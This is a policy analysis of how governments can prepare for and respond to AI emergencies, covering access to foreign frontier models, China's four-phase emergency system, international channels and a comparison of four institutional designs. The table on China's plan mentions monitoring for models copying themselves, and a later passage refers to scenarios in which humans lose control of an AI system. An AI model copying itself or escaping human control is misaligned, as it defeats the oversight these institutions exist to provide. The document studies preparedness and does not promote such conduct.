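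Getting institutions moving was useful in almost all of the 28 scenarios, but it was decisive at acceptable cost in only about 1, whereas containing a deployed model was decisive in about 9. A government that spent only on contact lists and committees would therefore be better prepared for most emergencies but rarely able to end one.

The ranking is as tentative as the rest of the pilot. It also assumes a generally competent government, which is optimistic for one that has recently lost a third of its cyber agency. Britain could apply the method to its existing assessment of 23 national response capabilities. In 2026, a red team assigned to find faults challenged the results of that assessment for the first time. No department is responsible for adding AI to the list of capabilities.

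### Everyday work that keeps people sharp

Exercises are occasional, so staff need daily work that uses the same skills. The Epidemic Intelligence Service is a good model. America's disease control agency founded it in 1951, partly out of fear of biological attack, and its officers spend their two-year terms investigating ordinary outbreaks. Rotation brings in new people, and former officers in health departments across the country become contacts who already know the methods.

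Testing new models helps keep AI institutes ready between emergencies. Wasil and colleagues propose adding inspectors based inside the laboratories and regular government interviews with AI company staff. Both would give officials current knowledge and a reason to talk to the people they would need in a crisis. Inspectors who stay too long may start to see things as the company does, so a government should move them between companies every year or two. An expert reserve could fill gaps, but only if enough permanent staff remain to direct it.

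Some extra duties would distract a response body from preparing for emergencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic industry of private AI testers by developing Inspect, its open-source testing software, and helping to set requirements for government suppliers. Unlike work on Inspect, advising on procurement is not close to what the institute does in an emergency, and it would tie the institute to the commercial success of firms whose work it might later have to criticise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge the risk of overstretching the institute's technical staff.

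### The case against a standing body

Sceptics can point to the cost of a standing body. The WannaCry attack of 2017 cost England's health service £92 million, and the AI Security Institute costs £66 million a year. The institute would have to prevent an attack of that size about every 17 months to cover its cost, which nobody could promise. The financial case therefore depends on rare disasters that are far more expensive, and on how much the institute helps to prevent them, which is very hard to measure. A government that doubts either part of this case might prefer to give existing agencies a duty that applies only in emergencies and a small budget to practise for it.

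A permanent body also has an incentive to find problems that justify its existence. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. Outside researchers regularly find such gaps too, so the claim is plausible. But if every test produces a warning, ministers cannot easily tell which warnings matter. It would help if the institute recorded its predictions and their outcomes, and if someone else decided whether to declare an emergency.

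The last objection is that permanent bodies prepare for the event that created them. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American planners adopted in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, and they kept shaping preparations long after the threats had changed, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The same thing may already be happening with AI. Mythos was good at hacking, and the classified benchmark that the government adopted two months later measures only hacking. South Korea also prepared for a repeat of its previous outbreak, and this helped because the next one happened to be another coronavirus.

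## Responding when the model was built in another country

Most governments have to respond to AI models that are built and run in other countries, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Even with a funded, staffed and rehearsed response team, these governments cannot order a foreign company to delay a release, and they usually have no right to test the model first. Many learn of the release from the news.

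### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain knew the most about Mythos. Its AI Security Institute had tested early versions of Mythos Preview before release. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

British banks also had a standing group for this kind of threat, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. It includes the chief executives of the eight largest banks and officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The group met on 22 April, 15 days after Anthropic's announcement, and called the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’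 for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator warned that the best models' cyber skills already exceeded those of a skilled human, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

Canada got access to Mythos through its government's cyber centre on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). A week after the announcement, a senator asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canadian agencies would get the model to test their own systems. Solomon had met Anthropic's leaders that morning but would not say, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the Bank of Canada had met the major lenders and the cyber centre had published guidance for businesses, so officials were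 warning people about a model they do not seem to have been able to examine.

The European Union waited longest for access. European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to ask for the model, and by 1 June Anthropic had agreed to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American ban of 12 June then cut off foreign users. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about five months after the first announcement.

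Washington influenced these dates even before the ban. Anthropic maintained that it needed American clearance before giving any foreign government access, and the administration had blocked some of its attempts to widen the programme, according to earlier reporting cited by Quartz (2026). Allied leaders met President Trump at the G7 summit in France within days of the ban. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The ban lasted about two more weeks. The allies could speak directly to Trump, who had the power to decide, but they had little to offer in return.

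Britain's early access to models was not guaranteed either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations did get it. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, the Financial Times reported, and the institute had no right to object. Anthropic did not explain the decision, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. The institute later tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so this may have been an exception.

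### What a government can do at home

The EU has the strongest legal position of the three, because the Commission's powers under the AI Act reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini said in The Next Web. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said in May that the Commission would, if necessary, use these powers to get access to Mythos once they took effect in August.

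That threat has limits. The unit responsible has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and the European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". It is unclear how the powers would apply to a model that a developer does not offer in Europe. If the Commission demanded a model that the US government had barred foreigners from using, the developer could not obey both, and an American company would almost certainly obey Washington.

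Governments without such a law can still pressure companies that want to do business there. After a tragedy in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raised questions about OpenAI's safety procedures, Solomon summoned the company to Ottawa within 48 hours. He asked it to report threats directly to Canadian police instead of only to the FBI, and sent Canada's AI safety institute to examine its procedures. This works when the company can fix the problem itself, but not when the decision belongs to a foreign agency such as the US Commerce Department, which Solomon could not have summoned.

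A government can also control how its own institutions use a foreign model. China did this in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by an Austrian programmer that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. The central government restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). The order reduced the number of important systems the agent could damage, though it did not remove OpenClaw from the internet. Such a restriction is much less useful against attackers, who will ignore it.

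Researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to secure access through guarantees between governments rather than commercial contracts. A guarantee would not have bound the Commerce Department if officials believed that national security was at stake, but it might have secured a few days' notice or an exemption for named cyber agencies, neither of which allies got in June.

### China's four-phase system

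China's plan for AI emergencies fits into the system it already uses for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, which are not binding, companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their own response afterwards.

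Zhang and colleagues think the plan is weakest before an emergency starts. China's existing rules focus on the content models produce, so a company can pass the required assessment without anyone checking whether its model could help build a weapon. They want the government to require developers to test for such abilities and to publish in advance which results would trigger which safeguards. The table shows some of their suggestions for each phase.

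| Phase | Aim | Suggested steps for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely | Set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them |
| Monitoring and early warning | Detect it early | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious use and for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Fix the fault, or suspend access to the model; report to the authorities |
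| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from it | Investigate without assigning blame; rehearse past incidents |

Local officials already know the existing system's phases and who is in charge, which is an advantage. But the guidelines, like Western reporting laws, start from incidents, so they are poorly suited to a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused. Foreign governments also learn little from the Chinese system. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 13 Chinese developers in which only three had published the results of any risk evaluation. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so other countries may have only the days after a release to find out what a model can do.

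### Channels between governments

Several international bodies could help in principle, but few could do anything within a week.

| Channel | Could it act within a week? |
|---|---|
| International network of AI security institutes | Members could compare test results if they already had the model and the developer allowed it. The network cannot order or declare anything |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No. Its main product is an annual report |
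| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No. Governments meet on a fixed timetable |
| United States and China | Leaders could talk the same day, but the official AI talks of 2024 left no procedure for an emergency call |
| "Five Eyes" cyber agencies (US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand) | Yes, for private warnings. They can also advise the public together |
| Financial Stability Board | It could brief regulators, but it has no power over a developer |
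| EU | Yes, legally, if it already had the evidence |

Intelligence partners can probably share information fastest, because they already exchange secrets and have staff with clearances. But their public advice came slowly. In a joint statement in June, the heads of the Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to strengthen their defences against frontier AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the message on 24 June, 78 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Most countries are outside the partnership and would have had to rely on news reports and Anthropic's statements.

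UN bodies include nearly every country, but they can move only as fast as most of those countries will accept. They could be useful before a release, by getting governments to agree on what counts as dangerous.

The lack of a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing matters more than the other gaps, because a release that alarms one government could look to the other like preparation for an attack. The usual precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. American and Chinese scientists already meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but they cannot make commitments for their governments.

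### Writing the treaty before the crisis

One response to this weakness is to accept that governments will not agree until something goes badly wrong, and to prepare for that moment. This is the argument of the Chatham House study that supplied several of the earlier crisis cases, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues' *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). They compare the interventionist response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the networked response to WannaCry and the improvised response to COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting international rules under four conditions:

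- Nobody can seriously dispute what went wrong.
- It hurts all the major powers about equally.
- It happens in a field where people already trust the experts.
- Bodies that can coordinate a response already exist.

The financial crisis met all four fairly well. COVID-19 met few of them, because governments argued over its origin and expert advice became a political issue.

Wilkinson and colleagues have only three cases for four conditions, so they cannot tell which conditions mattered. They also derived the conditions from the same cases the conditions are meant to explain. WannaCry is an awkward fit, because by their own account it changed British institutions but produced little international governance. The list is better read as a set of plausible obstacles than as a forecast.

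On that reading, Mythos was a poor candidate for new international rules. Cybersecurity has trusted experts and existing agencies, but there was no disaster to agree about, and the release helped American defenders first. A capability release may never create the political shock that the study's argument relies on, because governments are trying to act before anyone gets hurt.

The study recommends that governments draft treaties now and keep them ready. Each draft would have a fixed core, setting out what it covers and what countries must do, and separate modules that let negotiators adapt it to the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on the amendment in Kigali in 2016.

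Chernobyl is a better example for emergencies. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and exactly five months later governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects. Five months is very quick for a treaty but far too slow for responding to a dangerous model. A draft treaty would therefore help with the next emergency, but not with the one that prompted governments to sign it.

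The study's proposals for AI security institutes could have an effect sooner. The institutes would have formal duties in a crisis, backed by national powers that take effect when a preset condition is met. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict a service for a limited time and alert other countries, subject to courts and public scrutiny. A follow-on proposal would have institutes from allied countries form joint rapid-response teams, which Chatham House considers more feasible than a new international organisation.

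For a country without a frontier developer, the joint team is more valuable than new powers over companies at home. Those powers would not give Canada access to a model that exists only in California, whereas a British or American colleague on the team might already have tested it. But someone would have to settle beforehand whether the developer's agreement with one institute lets that institute share results with the others.

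### Exchanging response plans

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a Scenario Response Registry, a library of possible AI emergencies and plans for responding to them. For each emergency, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file an "if-then" plan, visible to the other participants, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted.

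The idea relies on experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster that strikes if the total is too low. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate, because each doubted that the others would pay. Governments similarly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Mengesha argues that they can tell each other how they would respond without first agreeing on how likely they are to have to.

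Exchanging plans in advance might have revealed the effects of the June ban. The US government's plan would have been to bar foreign nationals from a model if it learned of a serious jailbreak. Anthropic's would have been to switch the model off for everyone if it had to bar foreign nationals. Anyone who read both plans would have seen that the model would be shut down worldwide, including for American defenders, once the government learned of a serious jailbreak. Britain or Canada could then have asked for an exemption before the crisis.

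Companies and governments have good reasons not to share detailed response plans. A vague plan leaves room to bargain, and an adversary can learn from a published threshold how far it can go. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation or public computing power, and make companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Neither incentive works on governments, which would have to rely on reciprocity. The exchange would therefore probably begin among allies and cover a few simple matters, such as whom to call, how much notice to give and which foreign agencies would keep their access.

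### A single international declaration

Governments could let one body declare a global AI emergency, as the World Health Organization does for disease. The trigger could build on Gomez and colleagues' criteria for AI incidents, but these would have to cover dangerous capabilities as well as events after deployment.

The main benefit of a declaration would be to give all countries the same assessment on the same day, since most have no institute that can test a frontier model. It would also spare cautious officials from having to act first. A bank regulator in a small country who orders emergency repairs alone may look alarmist, and is likely to wait for others. National laws could also refer to the declaration, so that it automatically released money or opened defenders' access to a model.

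A national committee would depend on the developer for evidence about an unreleased model. An international committee would also depend on the host state, so it could declare nothing that the host state wanted to keep quiet. The United States has left the World Health Organization, and it is hard to imagine its government letting an international committee declare an American product a global emergency. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, according to The Next Web. A British-led network of institutes could therefore look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. China's cooperation would be no easier to get, since Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it cannot accept outside inspection of model weights.

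Secrecy is the other obstacle. A declaration about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 would have had to leave out the algorithms and the method to avoid helping attackers, so network managers could have learned little from it that was not already in the American warning.

These objections are strongest for an unreleased model and weakest for a published open-weight model. Any competent institute can test such a model without the host's permission, and attackers already have it, so a declaration could warn countries that have no testers of their own while revealing little to attackers. A government that wanted an international declaration could sensibly start with published open-weight models.

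For hosted models, a joint finding by institutes in two countries would be more realistic. Britain's cyber agency did something similar in December, without a treaty, when it confirmed the American warning. In the earlier example, one positive test result meant a 16 percent chance that a model was dangerous. If a second institute runs an equally good and fully independent test, both tests will flag about 16 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones in every 1,000, so the chance rises to about 62 percent. Under the earlier table of thresholds, that is high enough to justify shutting down a model already in wide use, while 16 percent justifies only delaying a release.

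The gain from having several institutes test a model depends on their tests being independent. Institutes that use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes, and the international network exists partly to get its members to share methods. Shared methods also make results easier to compare, so members might agree on how to report findings but keep some of their tests different.

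## One release, four designs: a worked comparison

This section compares how four designs would respond to the same invented event, because real institutions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter.

In this hypothetical case, a company plans to publish the weights of a capable AI model. Fourteen days before the release, its own testers find that the model helps with dangerous biology enough to get a trained biologist past problems that would normally stop them. The company is based in the country whose government has to respond.

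In the first run, the company tells the government on the day of the discovery. In the second, it tells nobody, and officials learn of the ability on the day the weights are released.

In practice, a government might get roughly two weeks between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised to publish the weights 12 days after the announcement (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

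The four designs are:

- A standing agency, which tests models all year and can itself order a developer to delay or withdraw one.
- An expert committee with triggered powers. It has a roster of members and a law that takes effect under stated conditions, but no testers of its own.
- An ad hoc group of ministers, who meet once the news breaks and use whatever powers their departments have.
- A technical unit with triggered powers. The unit tests models all year but cannot order anything. If it reports a finding that meets a stated condition, a named official can order a two-week hold, which lapses unless an independent panel renews it.

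### How long each design takes

The table adds up the five delays, in days, starting from the company's discovery. Asterisks mark assumptions. The other ranges come from real cases or existing rules.

| Delay | Standing agency | Expert committee | Ministers | Technical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, first run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice, second run | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Recognition | 7–22 | 14–30* | 14–30* | 7–22 |
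| Convening | 0–1* | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–1* |
| Authorisation | 1–14 | 1–8 | 1–56 | 1–3* |
| Delivery | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* |
| **Total, first run** | 9–38 | 16–41 | 16–89 | 9–27 |
| **Total, second run** | 23–52 | 30–55 | 30–103 | 23–41 |

The recognition range for the two designs with testers comes from assessments of two Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, came out seven days after Moonshot announced the model. For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) finished a fuller assessment 22 days after the release and published it nine days later. The table is based on the assumption that a government without testers would need at least a week longer to find outside scientists.

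Even 22 days may be optimistic for biology. The Kimi K3 test covered only hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did include sensitive biological questions, but it measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so it could show whether the model would answer but not whether the answers were right. CAISI also left the model's built-in safeguards in place, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

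For authorisation, the agency's upper figure is the 10 working days that the European Commission normally gives a company to respond. The committee's is the eight days that WHO's experts took to agree on COVID-19. The ministers' range runs from the ban on Mythos 5, which took hours, to the executive order, which took 56 days. The technical unit's three days come from Rasser's proposed 72-hour review.

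In the first run, only the agency and the technical unit can finish before publication on day 14, and only if the testers are quick. A short hold helps because the official can order it on a preliminary result. If that result arrives on day 7, the hold would be in place by day 12 even with the slowest convening, authorisation and delivery. A two-week hold that starts on the planned publication date ends on day 28, one day after the technical unit's slowest total. The agency could match this if its law let it act first and hear the company afterwards, so the two designs are nearly equal on speed.

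The committee's result depends heavily on the assumption about outside scientists. If its members accepted the developer's findings within the 48 hours that the health regulations allow for assessing a report, its total would fall to between 4 and 13 days, which always fits. Those findings would be a reasonable basis for a short hold, because few companies would exaggerate a danger that delays their own launch. The other designs could also accept the developer's findings, but none could rely on them if the company played down what it had found.

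The committee also needs a trigger that covers abilities found in testing. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), an earlier paper by Gomez and colleagues, sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard", but the first run has no incident to sort.

### What ministers did about Kimi K3

The American government's response to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, was ad hoc. Officials had 11 days between the announcement and the release of the weights, and they had the joint test results for only the last four. Around the time the results came out, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

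On 3 September, 49 days after the announcement, Sharma wrote that the administration was reportedly still weighing trade restrictions and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Officials had also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the models' developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder, citing The New York Times.

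This is weaker evidence against ministers than it looks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, so there was little reason to block it for its hacking skills. Moonshot was also beyond Washington's direct reach, unlike the invented company. The American testing framework would not have helped, because it relies on developers cooperating before release. Officials are handling Chinese models separately, as Hoefer explained in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Still, ministers spent weeks deciding what to do about a foreign open-weight model, which a written rule could have settled in advance.

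### When the weights are already public

In the second run every design fails to stop the release, because the company stays silent for all 14 days. A hold is then useless, so delivery instead means that the government has to warn hospitals, ask companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, and hand out whatever protective equipment it has stockpiled.

The fastest designs would respond at most about a week sooner than the others, a small gain compared with the months it takes to produce more equipment or a vaccine. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to set up screening of DNA orders and monitoring for new pathogens ahead of time, and any of the four designs would be much more useful with these in place.

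Even if a developer gives no notice of a release, the government may not be completely surprised. In July the British institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that this gap gives advance notice of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. Moonshot's model matched one that Anthropic had released about five months earlier. If testers found a dangerous biological ability in a hosted model, the government could start buying respirators before an open-weight model had the same ability. The gap in biology may be shorter or longer, but the government would probably notice it only under a design with permanent testers.

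The design of an institution also affects which run happens, because fear of an outright ban gives a company a reason to keep quiet.

### Accountability and preparedness

The two designs with testers do better on speed. The next table scores all four on the checks that lawmakers can build into emergency powers and on the preparation needed between emergencies.

| Question | Standing agency | Expert committee | Ministers | Technical unit |
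|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law set the trigger and limits beforehand? | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does a known person decide? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Does someone else judge the evidence? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does an order lapse by itself? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Accountability, out of 4** | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Do testers know the earlier models? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
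| Do the staff practise together? | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Do hospitals already have defences? | No | No | No | No |
| **Preparedness, out of 3** | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

A "yes" counts as 1 and a qualified answer as a half. The technical unit scores well partly because its features come from the proposals that did best in earlier comparisons. A legislature could write expiry dates and outside review into a standing agency's powers, which would raise the agency's score to about the same level.

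The best argument for the standing agency is that it has fewer hand-offs. The technical unit's finding has to reach an official who reads it, believes it and is willing to act, and then a panel has to meet within two weeks. Similar hand-offs delayed the British authorities before the run on Northern Rock. An agency that both tests and decides can avoid these delays, but it also has to judge its own work.

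No design gets a point for defences, since none buys masks. In this example, a partly prepared government would still be better off than an unprepared one. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, biological scenarios depended on few capabilities that had no substitute, unlike scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system.

### When blocking a release is expensive

In the earlier example, one positive test meant a 16 percent chance that a model was dangerous. That was enough to justify a two-week delay because a false alarm caused 1 unit of loss, while acting on a real danger prevented 20.

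Wrongly blocking an open-weight model can do much more harm than that. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face's staff could not use leading hosted models to analyse the attack, because the safeguards could not tell staff from attackers. They ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Many other people also depend on such models. Chinese open-weight models made up roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models, according to an essay in Lawfare.

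If a false alarm caused a loss of 5 units, the expected loss would be 4.2 from holding (0.84 × 5) and 3.2 from publishing (0.16 × 20). The threshold under the false-alarm rule would be 20 percent, so one positive test would no longer be enough to justify holding.

Officials could then ask for a second, independent test. In the earlier example, two independent positive tests raised the probability to about 62 percent, which would make the expected cost 1.9 for holding and 12.4 for publishing. This favours a design whose testers have partners abroad who can run their own tests in the same two weeks. The Kimi K3 evaluation was joint, so it would count as one test.

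Officials could also choose a milder measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the choice between fully open and fully closed models. During a hold, the company might offer the model on its own servers, where it could screen requests. If that cut the loss caused by a false alarm from 5 units to 2, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent, and one test would justify the hold.

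An agency that could only ban a model outright would face a higher threshold for acting and might have to do nothing. High costs therefore make a range of powers more valuable than responding a few days sooner.

A government that required developers to prove their open models safe could end up blocking nearly all of them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the standard for approving such a model might be "prohibitively high" because attackers can remove its safeguards.

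### If the company hosts the model

Now suppose the company keeps the weights and sells access. Missing the release date by a week no longer causes the full 20 units of harm, because the company can still switch the model off. If a truly dangerous model does 1 unit of harm a week, a response in 9 days allows 1.3 units of harm and a response in 16 days allows 2.3.

Ministers do much better here. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the June shutdown about seven hours after the government's letter arrived, though the evidence was the weak point.

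Good evidence matters more here because waiting does less harm. If a false alarm also does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is still 50 percent, so officials should normally wait for a second test. The expert committee could then rank above the standing agency, since it has stronger checks, costs less in quiet years, and can call on outside testers once the model is public. The technical unit still has the best combination of scores, but its lead is much smaller.

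This result could reverse if the dangerous capability were in biology. People keep the instructions they receive, so a week's access might do far more harm than a week's access to a hacking tool whose targets defenders can patch. If that harm were 6 units, the threshold would fall to 14 percent, so a single positive test would justify a pause. Speed would matter again, and the designs with testers would regain most of their advantage.

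### A checklist for any proposed institution

These questions apply to a new agency, a committee or a clause in a bill.

- How many days pass between a developer's discovery and a practical effect in the slowest case? A design that needs more than 11 would have missed Kimi K3.
- Can it learn of an ability that a company finds in testing, including in a model the company never releases?
- Can its testers judge whether a dangerous answer is correct, and do they test open-weight models with the safeguards removed?
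- Which body leads in each kind of emergency? Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming the lead body beforehand, and the office within it where possible.
- Can the person who decides order something milder than a ban?
- Does the company get the evidence along with the order, and a quick way to answer it?
- What happens to the order if everyone forgets about it? It should lapse.
- Is a developer that reports honestly better off than one that hides the same finding?
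- What can the institution do about a model from another country?
- Which defences has somebody already paid for, and who will hand them out?
- When did the staff last face an exercise without knowing the answer in advance?
- Does anyone outside the institution count its false alarms and missed warnings?

### Signs that a design is failing

A standing agency is in trouble when its reviews keep running past their deadlines or every test ends in a warning. It is also a bad sign if developers never challenge its orders, because they may be afraid of what the agency will do at their next review.

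An expert committee can decay without anyone noticing. Members change jobs, their security clearances expire, and the threshold for calling a meeting stays the same while models improve. The clearest sign of failure is that the committee first meets after the weights are public. Another sign is repeated requests for more data, especially when only the developer can supply it.

With ministers, the signs are usually visible from outside. Departments contradict one another, or threaten action for weeks without ordering anything. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a subtler problem as "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the problems they happen to hear about and not those that developers hide. If most interventions start with a phone call from a company's rival, ministers are probably missing other dangers.

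A technical unit is failing when its findings go unanswered, so someone should publish how long the named official takes to reply to each one. A second sign of failure is that officials renew holds routinely, which can turn a two-week measure into a permanent licence requirement. A third is that the unit no longer gets new models before release and so can't warn anyone in time.
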